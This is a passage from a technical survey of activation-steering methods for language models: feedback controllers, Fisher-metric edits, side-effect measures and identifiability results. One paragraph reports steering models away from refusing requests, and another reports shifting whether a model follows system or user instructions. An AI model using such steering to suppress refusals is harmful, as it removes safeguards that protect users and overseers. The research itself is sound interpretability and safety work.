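Skifstad and colleagues call their method Activation-LQR (A-LQR). For each layer, they compute a difference of means between examples with and without a feature, such as non-toxic and toxic text. Its length is μₖ, and vₖ is the same vector rescaled to length 1. The feature value of an activation is vₖᵀzₖ, and its target is λμₖ, where the user chooses λ. (This λ sets the target and has nothing to do with damping.)

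The shortest edit that puts the activation on target is (λμₖ − vₖᵀzₖ)vₖ, the same formula as the graft of Tan and colleagues. A-LQR treats the negative of this vector as the deviation and multiplies by the gain:

uₖ = (λμₖ − vₖᵀzₖ)Kₖvₖ

The product Kₖvₖ doesn't depend on the prompt, so each layer has a fixed steering vector and feedback sets only its strength. The Jacobians influence that vector's direction and length. Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, at the average activation of the examples that have the feature, and edit only the last token position.

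The method can track several features at once. In an experiment that steered Llama-3-8B towards football and church together, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5 increased the share of stories that mentioned football from 14% to 90%, and the share that mentioned church from 2% to 62%.

### How linear the layers are

Using one set of gains for every prompt requires each layer's Jacobian to stay similar across prompts. The main evidence that it does is the earlier comparison of Jacobians from Gemma-2-2B. Skifstad and colleagues found comparable patterns in Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3-8B. Jacobians were more similar among prompts of one kind, such as code, than between code and Japanese text.

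Similar Jacobians don't show how far each linear approximation holds, so the researchers also measured the error directly. They used the controller to make the activations on one prompt follow those recorded on another. At each layer, they recorded the remainder rₖ, the part of the block's true response that the Jacobian missed. If ‖rₖ‖ ≤ ½Lₖ‖δzₖ‖², the deviation satisfies

‖δzₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖‖δz₁‖ + Σᵢ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖(‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δzᵢ‖²)

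where the sum runs over the layers before k. Each Φ is a product of the matrices A − K and describes how an error grows or shrinks on its way to layer k. The term εᵢ appears because passing an average activation through a layer doesn't give exactly the next layer's average.

The measured error stayed below this bound at every layer in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B. The paper plots the error relative to the typical activation size but gives no single figure for it. The constants Lᵢ are the largest values observed in sampled runs, so the bound is a consistency check, not a guarantee for new prompts. On adversarial prompts, or when the activations of a Japanese prompt were steered to follow those of a code prompt, the bound became much looser, but the error remained stable.

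Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) extend the method to video in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*. One activation in a video model has about 88 million entries, and a full Jacobian would take over 30 petabytes, so they control only 64 directions taken from pairs of contrasting prompts. Jacobians from 20 prompts differed much less from one another than random matrices did.

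That comparison makes the approximation look better than it is. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) expresses the Jacobian of a block as the identity plus the derivative of what the block adds, so all the Jacobians share a term that random matrices lack. Still, the controller reduced the share of unsafe videos from 36.9% to 14.6% on one model, compared with 26.1% for the best alternative.

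### Steering results

For toxicity, Skifstad and colleagues had each model continue 1,000 prompts, five times over. They compared A-LQR with up to six published steering methods and with S-PID, a controller they built that tracks the same targets without using Jacobians. These are the percentages of toxic continuations:

| Model | Unsteered | Best published method | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
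| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 1.62 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | 2.44 | 2.32 | 1.12 |

The comparison includes only one or two published methods for the two largest models. Qwen-2.5-3B was an exception because a simpler method reached 0.04%, while A-LQR reached 0.12%. Both methods more than doubled the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model.

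TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. A-LQR raised it from 46% to 64% on Llama-3-8B and from 55% to 85% on Qwen-2.5-32B, while S-PID reached 63% and 79% on the same models. The researchers computed the feature direction from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the test version, so part of the gain may be specific to those questions.

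The comparison with S-PID is the best test of whether the Jacobians help, since both methods use the same feature and the same feedback. At equal λ, S-PID usually removed more toxicity but damaged the text sooner. Equal λ doesn't mean equally strong edits, however, because the penalty R holds A-LQR short of its target. It is fairer to compare settings that leave similar amounts of toxicity. The table does this for a harder set of prompts, using the share of word pairs that are distinct as a rough measure of text quality:

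| Model | Distinct pairs, unsteered | S-PID: toxicity, distinct pairs | A-LQR: toxicity, distinct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 1.0%, 0.40 | 0.8%, 0.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.4%, 0.58 | 1.0%, 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.63 | 4.7%, 0.58 | 4.2%, 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 2.7%, 0.54 | 3.7%, 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 | 1.0%, 0.63 | 1.5%, 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.0%, 0.67 | 0.0%, 0.76 |

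A-LQR does better on the Qwen models and S-PID does better on the Gemma models. The Llama results are closer. For example, with Llama-3.2-1B at about 7% toxicity, S-PID keeps more distinct pairs than A-LQR (0.60 against 0.54). Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from tracking a target at every layer, with the Jacobians helping only on some models.

A-LQR slowed text generation by about a quarter to a third. Llama-3-8B went from 47 to 34 tokens per second, while adding a fixed vector barely slowed it. The gain matrices also took 2.0 GB of memory, on top of 9.6 GB for the model. Most of this overhead looks avoidable for a fixed set of features, because the control formula needs only the product Kₖvₖ. For one feature in Llama-3-8B, that means storing about 130,000 numbers instead of half a billion.

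### Errors that feedback corrects

Suppose a feature starts at 0 and should have the value 10. The linear model predicts that layers leave the feature unchanged, but each layer shrinks it by 20%. A single edit adds 10 at the first layer. With feedback, we measure the feature's value before each layer and add 10 minus that value after the layer.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
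| single edit | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| feedback | 10 | 8 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Feedback compensates for most of the model's error without identifying its cause, so it would respond in the same way to an unusual prompt or to a layer that counteracts the edit.

But the value settles at 8.3, below the target of 10. The edit is proportional to the current error, so it would be zero at the target, and the next layer would then shrink the feature again. A-LQR has the same weakness even when its Jacobians are correct. The scalar solution compared the target with az, the value predicted for the next layer, whereas A-LQR compares it with the current value. The two agree only if the layer would map an activation at one target to the next target without an edit.

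Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, prove that common steering methods leave an offset of this kind. They add an integral term, which sums the errors from earlier layers and keeps adjusting the activations until the offset is gone. This term can't cancel disturbances in directions that the layer's average Jacobian doesn't reach. Skifstad and colleagues object that the method computes its corrections in advance from average activations, so it doesn't respond to the current prompt. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) also finds that an integral term reduces the offset when activations respond linearly to steering.

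### Errors that feedback can't see

A-LQR measures one number per layer for each feature. If an edit shifts the activation in a direction orthogonal to vₖ, that number stays the same and the controller doesn't respond.

The controlled feature may also be the wrong one. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on prompts where the system's instructions conflict with the user's. Without steering, the model followed the system in 13% of coherent responses. Adding the most effective direction at layer 12 raised this to 53%, but the direction that best separated the two outcomes in the activations raised it to only 16%. A controller could hold that second feature exactly on target and hardly change the model's behaviour.

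They also tried moving the activation to a fixed value along the best direction, which is feedback at a single layer. This reached 52%, about the same as adding a fixed vector, and mainly helped keep the text coherent at extreme strengths.

Choosing the direction by its effect on later layers can improve steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts linear classifiers to directions with a large downstream effect. This raised the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means, which supports A-LQR's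 choice of feature.

When Skifstad and colleagues steered models away from refusing requests, the refusals stopped, but the models often still didn't do what the prompt asked. Editing every token position instead of only the last one reduced the problem. The researchers suggest that complying and not refusing have related but distinct representations.

A more direct solution is to measure the outcome, as *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does for models that control robots. To steer height, it sets a target of twice the initial height and adjusts the edit according to the remaining difference. There is no equivalent measurement between two layers of a language model, because a sentence's toxicity is unknown until the model has written it. LQR could instead penalize errors in chosen logits at the last layer, which would relate the edits to the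 output through the Jacobian, at least for the next token.

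## Side effects on outputs that should not change

An edit computed by inversion controls only the outputs that have a row in the Jacobian. In the earlier example with rows (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the shortest edit that raised output 2 by 1 also raised output 1 by 1. Holding output 1 fixed changed the edit from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0, 1, 0), which is √2 times as long.

Holding one output fixed makes the edit 1/sin θ times as long, where θ is the angle between the two rows. Here θ is 45°, so the edit is about 1.4 times as long. At 10° it would be almost six times as long. The edit must therefore lengthen most to protect the outputs that an unprotected edit would disturb most.

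A language model has far more outputs than the calculation includes. Tan and colleagues compute four rows per question, one for each answer letter, while Qwen2.5-7B scores more than 150,000 tokens. Their edits could change the scores of all the other tokens. Such an unintended change is an *off-target effect*. To limit these effects, one can list the outputs to preserve and restrict the edit to the null space of their rows, or penalize each edit according to how much it changes the model's whole prediction.

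### A list of outputs to keep

Put the gradients of the outputs to keep into the rows of a matrix K. As before, the matrix P = I − K⁺K removes from any vector the part that would change them. If g is the gradient of the output to raise, the shortest edit that raises it by y and leaves the others alone is

d = (y/‖Pg‖²) Pg

In the example, K has the single row (2, 0, 0), so P sets the first number to zero and Pg is (0, 1, 0). The pseudo-inverse gives the same edit when the target change is zero for each output that should not change.

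Image researchers have used this projection to edit one part of a picture and keep the rest. In 2021 Jiapeng Zhu and colleagues applied it to generative adversarial networks, which turn a short code into a picture. They used the Jacobian of one region, such as the eyes, to find code changes that alter it, then projected those changes onto the null space of the surrounding area's Jacobian. In *Optimizing Latent Space Directions For GAN-based Local Image Editing*, Pajouheshgar, Zhang and Süsstrunk (2021) instead trained directions to score well on a measure of how local an edit is, using a segmentation network to mark the parts of the image.

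Later work applied the projection to diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) introduced LOCO Edit, in which the user marks a region with a mask. The method finds an editing direction from the Jacobian for that region and projects it onto the null space of the Jacobian for everything outside the region. It then adds the projected direction to the partly denoised picture and lets the model complete it. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) instead splits each region's Jacobian into a part shared with other regions and a part specific to that region.

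A language model's outputs don't divide as neatly as a picture, in which a user can mark regions. Protecting every token would generally make any edit impossible, because 150,000 rows can easily span all 3,584 dimensions. Protecting a short list leaves outputs that aren't on it free to change. For example, swapping France for China also changed the capital the model gave for Germany, and only someone who already suspected this problem would have put Germany on the list. Even if a token's logit stays fixed, its probability can change, because softmax also depends on all the other logits.

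### A price on every change

We can penalize a change in output 1 instead of forbidding it. In the example, this has the same effect as the heavier weight on the first number did earlier, and a larger penalty brings the edit closer to (0, 1, 0). Protecting a list of outputs therefore amounts to putting an infinite penalty on changes to each of them.

The KL divergence between the old and new predictions measures how much an edit changes the probabilities of all tokens together. For a small edit, it is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its current probability, as Entesari, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026). Raising every logit equally gives zero divergence because it changes no probabilities. Slightly changing the logit of a very improbable token adds almost nothing to the divergence.

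In the first miniature example, "8" had a probability of 73% and "6" had 27%. If an edit lowers the logit of "8" by 1 and raises the logit of "6" by 1, the estimated divergence is 0.39 and the exact divergence is 0.46.

When the final-layer vector moves by Δz, the logits change by W_U Δz. The variance of these changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is ΔzᵀHΔz, where H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows under the same weights. H is called the *Fisher information* of the softmax.

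### Steering at the output layer

The penalty is simplest to use on the final vector, where no Jacobian is needed. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) start from a linear probe β, a direction whose dot product with the final vector z indicates how strongly a concept is present. They look for the z that gives this dot product a chosen value while changing the prediction as little as possible.

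The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to z is φ(z) − φ(z₀), where z₀ is the original vector and φ(z) is the average unembedding row, weighted by the predicted probabilities. At the constrained minimum this gradient must be a multiple of β, so

φ(z) = φ(z₀) + tβ

for some number t. Ordinary steering adds β to z, whereas this method, called *dual steering*, adds β to φ(z). The result holds for edits of any size.

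In practice the method takes many small steps, each solving HΔz = εβ for a small ε. The equation can fail when the model is nearly certain. If the only likely tokens are "father" and "uncle", H contains no direction that leads from "father" to "mother". Park and colleagues therefore add a damping term. A damped step first spreads the probability over more tokens, which brings the missing direction into H.

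They represent a concept by pairs of tokens that differ in one attribute, such as "father" and "mother". A clean edit moves probability within the pairs and leaves everything else alone. Here is an invented example for the prompt "He is my":

| Next token | Before | Clean edit | Leaky edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| mother | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| friend | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| boss | 20% | 20% | 35% |

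Both edits make "mother" five times as probable as "father", but the leaky one also moves half of the pair's probability to unrelated words.

Park and colleagues measure leakage by the total probability of the pairs, which falls from 60% to 30% in the leaky edit. They also treat each pair as a single item and compute the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over items, which is 0 for the clean edit and 0.19 for the leaky one. A third measure is how much the ranking of the items changes, with most weight on the items that were probable before the edit.

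One test gave Gemma-3-4B a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering towards third-person verbs moved much of the probability to the word "to" along the way. Dual steering moved it directly from words such as "maintain" to "maintains". Dual steering did better on all three measures in the main examples, which also included steering from English to French and towards several image concepts.

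Ordinary steering sometimes preserved the other tokens well too. This happened most often when β was a difference of means between final vectors, because adding that direction kept the pairs' total probability roughly constant. Even then, the ranking of the remaining tokens could change.

The proof that dual steering disturbs the other tokens least depends on the strong assumption that all final vectors with the same value along the probe give the concept the same probability. A probe trained on a limited set of examples may not satisfy this once steering moves the vector away from those examples.

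### Carrying the cost back to earlier layers

Most edits act many layers before the output. *FishBack* extends the cost to those layers with the Jacobian J of the final vector. An edit d moves the final vector by about Jd, so

KL ≈ ½ (Jd)ᵀH(Jd) = ½ dᵀGd, where G = JᵀHJ

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested this formula for small edits on 11 models. In 99 measurements, the actual divergence was 0.95 to 1.22 times the predicted divergence, with a median ratio of 1.000.

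The concept score is the dot product of β with the final vector, so its gradient at the edited layer is q = Jᵀβ. The earlier formula for a weighted cost, with G as the cost matrix, then gives the cheapest edit that raises the score by ρ:

d = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

The formula uses the pseudo-inverse instead of the inverse because G is usually singular. It also requires q to lie in the column space of G, which damping handles in practice.

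Suppose G has eigenvalues 100 and 1, and q has components (1, 1) along the corresponding eigenvectors. A step along q that raises the score by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), and its side effect is 12.6. The corrected step is about (0.01, 0.99), which raises the score by the same amount with a side effect of 0.50, about 25 times smaller. If q were (1, 0), the two steps would be identical. The correction therefore helps only when q combines directions with different eigenvalues.

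In GPT-2 Small, the condition number of G is on the order of 10⁷, and even the closest multiple of the identity matrix differed from G by more than 97% of G's size. This is why *FishBack* needs the heavy damping described earlier.

For the 8-billion-parameter models, *FishBack* keeps only the 50 strongest directions of G and restricts H to the 1,000 most probable tokens. Only three to six directions mattered by a measure that discounts weak ones, so 50 seems ample for predicting an edit's side effects. It may be less adequate for choosing an edit, because the exact solution relies most on the directions with the smallest side effects, while the approximation takes the inverse within the 50 directions with the largest.

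*FishBack* adjusts the damped solution so that the cosine between the edit and q is 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models. This is meant to help when the solution points too far away from q, but in the larger models the solution's median cosine with q was already between 0.68 and 0.87, so the adjustment usually turns the edit further away from q.

The quadratic form can also set the strength of a steering vector obtained another way. For a unit vector v, keeping the divergence below ε requires a strength of at most √(2ε/(vᵀGv)), to second order. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) limits the length of its vector with a bound of this kind, derived from the Jacobian of the later layers. For ordinary steering vectors, length alone can predict relative divergence well. Across 27 groups of concepts in Gemma-2-2B, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026)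 found a correlation of 0.96 between a vector's length and the divergence it caused.

### Tests on verb forms

*FishBack* tested three changes to a verb, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". The prompts were passages of web text cut off where the model's three most probable next tokens were all verb forms from the chosen pairs, with a combined probability of at least 70%. Each method raised the new form's share of the pairs' probability to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. *FishBack* compared the methods' off-target divergence at each level.

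The table gives the median ratio of the other method's divergence to that of *FishBack*, so a value of 2 means that the other method disturbed the remaining tokens twice as much. The results for the two larger models cover only the early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference of means | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| the weakest of five published methods | 6.52 | 3.50 | 3.61 |
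| the best of the five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| the same procedure without the metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the most informative because it isolates the contribution of G. Steering along q alone, with everything else unchanged, disturbed the other tokens 1.3 to 2.5 times as much. Individual cases varied widely around the medians. On GPT-2 Small, the difference of means did as well or better in about 30% of cases.

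The Jacobian matters as much as the Fisher information. Applying H at an earlier layer without carrying it back through J made the median divergence 1.35 to 2.72 times as large on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times as large on Qwen3-8B. Without J, H barely changed the direction in the early and middle layers of the larger models, where the cosine with q stayed at about 0.95. On GPT-2 Small, H changed the direction, but the result was worse than steering along q at three of the four layers.

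### The deep layers

The advantage disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models. Of each model's 18 comparisons at that depth (one per combination of verb form and competing method), only one was significant in Llama-3-8B and two in Qwen3-8B. In GPT-2 Small, all 18 were significant at layer 11 of 12.

*FishBack* attributes the loss of this benefit partly to a drop in the condition number, κ. Correcting the metric can reduce side effects by at most a factor of (κ + 1)²/(4κ), or roughly κ/4. But this limit can't explain the difference between layers in Llama-3-8B. The condition number was about 4,000 at both layer 16 and layer 24, which allows up to a 1,000-fold reduction at either, yet 10 of 18 comparisons were significant at layer 16 and only one at layer 24.

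The orientation of q may better explain the size of the saving. At the deep layers, the saving was larger when q lay more along directions that strongly affect the prediction, with correlations of 0.50 in Llama-3-8B and 0.62 in Qwen3-8B. In GPT-2 Small the correlations were weak or negative, but they are based on only 13 to 28 cases per layer.

### What the comparison leaves out

Three verb forms are a narrow test, because the words in each pair are closely related and the model was already about to produce one of them. *FishBack* argues that testing more concepts is unnecessary because, in theory, the corrected step never has larger side effects than the plain one. That argument applies to small steps taken exactly along the solution. It doesn't establish how large the benefit would be for a change such as honesty or refusal, or for the modified direction that the method applies.

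The measure of side effects is also incomplete. *FishBack* discards the verb pairs, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and computes the divergence between the rescaled distributions. The leaky edit in the table for "He is my" would score zero, since "friend" and "boss" are still as likely as each other.

The complete off-target divergence has three parts: the change in the pairs' total probability m, the change in how that probability is distributed among the pairs, and the reported measure, weighted by 1 − m. *FishBack* says that the reported part dominates because the pairs have little probability, but it selected prompts on which they had at least 70%, so the weight is at most 0.3. A method that moved probability away from verbs altogether could still score well on the reported measure.

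The comparisons include only cases in which both methods reached the target. In Qwen3-8B, *FishBack* reached 75% of its targets at the early layer and 68% at the middle one, while the version without the metric reached 36% and 23%. The 2.45 in the table therefore comes from a minority of cases. One of the published methods reached only 13% of its targets at the earliest layer tested in GPT-2 Small. The restriction understates the benefit if the competing method would have caused the most damage in the excluded cases, but those cases have no divergence at the target to compare.

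The failures of the version without the metric are odd because its edits follow the gradient q, which to first order is the shortest way to the target. Perhaps q changes quickly as the activation moves, which would make any edit based on derivatives unreliable in those cases.

### One corrected edit for many prompts

*FishBack* computes a new edit for each prompt. Picozzi tested whether the correction still works when many prompts share one edit. The method averages an objective's gradients over four *donor* prompts and averages G over four *reference* prompts whose predictions should stay the same. It then solves for one change to the activation at the last prompt position, at a layer slightly before the middle of the model, and applies that change to eight new prompts without further computation.

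The experiment used four models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and two objectives: preferring true statements and avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The average effect on the new prompts was in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength. For the same effect on the donor prompts, the corrected edit disturbed the reference texts about one-sixth to one-third as much as the plain gradient did. Averaging the metric G over the donor prompts instead at least doubled the disturbance, so the choice of prompts for the metric matters.

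Even the strongest edit raised the log-odds on the donor prompts by only 0.2, which would turn a probability of 50% into 55%. The reference texts were continuations of the same four prompts used to compute the metric. The test therefore shows that an averaged metric protects outputs on the prompts used to compute it, but does not show how well it protects outputs on other prompts.

Picozzi also measured edits computed separately for each prompt, and found much larger reductions in divergence than *FishBack* did. Across 11 models, steering along the gradient caused on average 11.8 times as much divergence as the corrected step at a quarter of the model's depth, and 6.6 times as much at three quarters. Quantities measured before the edit predicted the reduction well, with a median ratio of measured to predicted reduction of 0.97. Across three increasing edit sizes, the average ratio fell from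 0.92 to 0.76.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Picozzi uses smaller models, applies the damped solution itself, and makes smaller changes. It also measures the change in the whole prediction, whereas *FishBack* counts only the tokens outside the verb pairs.

One of Picozzi's experiments suggests that the correction can also help with large edits. On 30 facts in GPT-2, both the corrected and the plain edit raised the log-odds of a chosen answer by 5, multiplying its odds by about 150. The plain edit disturbed other tokens 10.6 times as much as the corrected one.

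Damping with αI also penalizes the ordinary length of d, which, unlike dᵀGd, depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Picozzi stretched the coordinates of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and solved again using the identity matrix in the new coordinates. After mapping the new solution back to the original coordinates, the typical difference from the old solution was larger than the old solution. Stretching the damping matrix along with the coordinates removed the difference.

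### Fitted effect maps

Another way to predict side effects is to try many steering vectors and record what each one does. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) did this on Gemma-2-2b. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The researchers added 50,000 different vectors at one layer and measured how each changed the features of the model's output. They then fitted a linear map,

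ŷ = xM + b

where x is the steering vector, ŷ is the predicted change in every feature, and b is the change that occurs whatever the vector.

The map M plays the same role as a Jacobian, but it is fitted by regression on edits of realistic size, so it can capture effects that a derivative misses. It also identifies thousands of possible side effects by name, which four answer logits or a single divergence cannot do.

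The follow-up paper, *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025), multiplies the list of wanted feature changes by M, rescales the result to length 1, and subtracts Mb, also rescaled to length 1. Because x is a row vector, multiplying the list by M applies the transpose of this map rather than its inverse, so a zero in the list doesn't hold that feature fixed. Subtracting Mb counteracts features that tend to rise with any steering vector, but it can't correct an overlap between two particular features.

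Inverting the map would address those overlaps, but an exact solution would rarely exist because a sparse autoencoder usually has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions. A damped inverse could still balance the wanted changes against the unwanted ones, much as G does for token probabilities.

### Longer texts

The measures of side effects based on G so far cover only the next token. An edit can leave the next-token prediction almost unchanged and still affect the rest of the answer, because attention carries information from the edited position to later ones. Each new token also becomes part of the input for later predictions.

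Entesari and colleagues penalize output changes over whole responses. They add a separate vector to the final-layer vector at each position and adjust these added vectors to raise the response's score from a reward model. The penalty is half of uᵀHu, summed over all positions, where u is the vector added at a position and H is averaged over unsteered responses. The method follows gradients, so it doesn't need an inverse. They prove that the gradient of this penalty matches the gradient of the divergence over the whole response, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the size of the edits.

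They compared several penalties on 100 prompts with a model of 1.2 billion parameters:

| Penalty | Reward | Length of the edit | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.31 | 475 | 162 |
| ordinary length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| direct estimate of the divergence | 8.49 | 459 | 120 |
| output cost | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |

Compared with no penalty, the output penalty shortened the edit by 28% and reduced the divergence by 71%. If the divergence grew with the square of the edit's length, the shorter length alone would only roughly halve it. The penalty therefore seems to have changed the direction of the edits as well as their size.

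The other rows are harder to interpret because the penalties weren't equally strong. The length penalty kept the divergence close to zero, but its reward was lower than the 8.89 obtained by picking the best of 256 unsteered responses. The researchers also measured the divergence on unsteered text, so the measurement leaves out the model's predictions after a steered response takes a different course.

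A measure of an edit based on outputs also does not account for whether the edited activation resembles any that the model normally produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares this measure with a distance derived from recorded activations. Under that distance, the shortest path between two activations follows the region that natural activations occupy, even where a straight line would leave it.

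## Whether a computed edit matches the model's own representations

An edit can change a model's answer from "8" to "6" without being the change that occurs inside the model when a prompt leads it to answer "6". For control, changing the answer is enough. To explain how the model represents animals, one must also assume several other things:

1. Adding the edit to the activation makes the model give the target output.
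2. No other edit would have the same effect.
3. Some prompt leads the model to the edited activation, or close to it.
4. The later layers process the edited activation as they process natural activations that lead to this output.

If all four premises hold, the edit is the same change that the model itself undergoes. Running the edited model tests only the first premise. Simple counting shows that the second is false for a typical inversion, and the last two can be false even when the edit works perfectly.

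### Many edits with the same effect

Under the linear approximation, an edit to a D-dimensional activation that produces m independent target outputs can still vary in D − m directions without changing those outputs. Analysts choose the shortest such edit by convention, and it need not match how the model represents the change.

For the earlier Jacobian with rows (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the shortest edit that raises output 2 by 1 and leaves output 1 unchanged is (0, 1, 0). If earlier layers always raise the activation's third number by 2 when they raise its second by 1, the natural change is (0, 1, 2). Both changes have the same effect on the two outputs, but the cosine between them is only 0.45.

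Let Δ be a natural change in the activation. If the linear approximation is exact, inverting the output change JΔ gives J⁺JΔ, the part of Δ in the row space of J. If Δ pointed in a random direction, this part would hold about m/D of its squared length. With m = 4 logits and D = 3,584 dimensions, that is 0.1%, and the cosine between the computed and natural changes is about 0.03. Natural changes aren't random with respect to J, but a small cosine, like those between Activation Flow's directions and the honest ones, doesn't show that either direction is wrong.

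Park and colleagues argue that two vectors should count as close if they lead to similar predictions. By that standard, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) are the same edit, so measuring distance by outputs doesn't determine which one to choose either.

### Steering vectors that behaviour can't identify

Sohan Venkatesh and Ashish Mahendran Kurapath make a similar argument about steering vectors in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They call a vector identifiable if no vector in another direction gives the same outputs on every prompt at every strength. Their theorem states that, to first order, no steering vector is identifiable. It assumes that the model is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering has some effect. The proof adds a vector from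 the null space of J to the steering vector.

This requires a null space, which is less certain to exist here than for an inversion with four target logits, because the outputs are now the logits of the whole vocabulary and their gradients can span the entire activation space. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on a low effective rank, which means that many directions have a very small but possibly nonzero effect. The proof also treats the null space as the same for every prompt, although J changes from prompt to prompt.

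They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with difference-of-means vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the scores that automatic classifiers gave the text by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also compared each difference of means with the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Since the vectors were partly opposed, such a small difference may mean that neither had much effect on the trait.

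The logits changed far more than the classifier scores. For formality in Llama, steering moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 64. In Qwen, the distances were 44 and 41. These perpendicular directions are therefore not in the null space of the full Jacobian.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular one did. In the Llama example, the replacement changed them by 137. But replacing the steering vector also removes its own effect. If the two effects are roughly perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem gives an expected change of √(119² + 64²) = 135, so the comparison doesn't show that perpendicular directions are unusually harmless.

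Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space has a similar weakness. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and found that 57 to 63 directions accounted for nearly all the variation in Llama. However, 200 activations can't span more than 200 directions, and a direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output strongly. They acknowledge that they haven't shown the two kinds of null space to be the same. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that many different vectors have indistinguishable effects on a coarse measure of behaviour.

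### Activations that no prompt produces

A model accepts finitely many prompts up to its maximum length, so the activations it can reach are isolated points in a continuous space. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that steering produces an activation none of these prompts can produce, with probability 1 over the random choice of the model's initial weights.

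Their main theorem covers difference-of-means vectors. It assumes that the model's activation functions are real-analytic, that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, that training takes finitely many steps, and that the example prompts vary in length and wording. Like Tan and colleagues' proof about independent rows, the proof uses the fact that a real-analytic function is almost never zero if it is nonzero somewhere. The squared distance between a steered activation and the activation on some other prompt is a real-analytic function of the weights. The researchers construct weights for which this distance isn't zero, so the two activations are almost never equal.

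They also prove the result for random steering vectors. For a vector designed to match another prompt's activation exactly, they prove that the match almost surely fails at the next token. None of these theorems covers edits computed by inversion, but the argument would probably extend to them, since the pseudo-inverse is also a well-behaved function of the weights wherever the rows of J are linearly independent.

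Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from activations in three models with up to about a billion parameters. Their search tries every token at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves to the next. It recovered the prompt from natural activations in every model, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token. The nearest token was usually the original one, and the prompt rebuilt from the nearest tokens led to unsteered behaviour.

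In another test, the prompt included up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With enough examples, the model began to behave as if steered, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Similar behaviour can evidently come from different internal states.

We can't infer much about how unnatural an activation is from the fact that it is almost surely unreachable. A random real number is almost surely not an integer, but it is always within 0.5 of one. Similarly, adding a billionth to one entry of a natural activation would generally make it unreachable, so the theorem doesn't distinguish a harmless rounding error from an edit that disrupts the model.

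Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work. Their measured distances suggest that steered activations aren't very close to reachable ones, but the search considered only prompts of the original length. Ordinary distance also includes differences that don't affect the later layers' output. If the nearest reachable activation differs from the edited one by e, the outputs differ by about Je, which can be small even when e is large.

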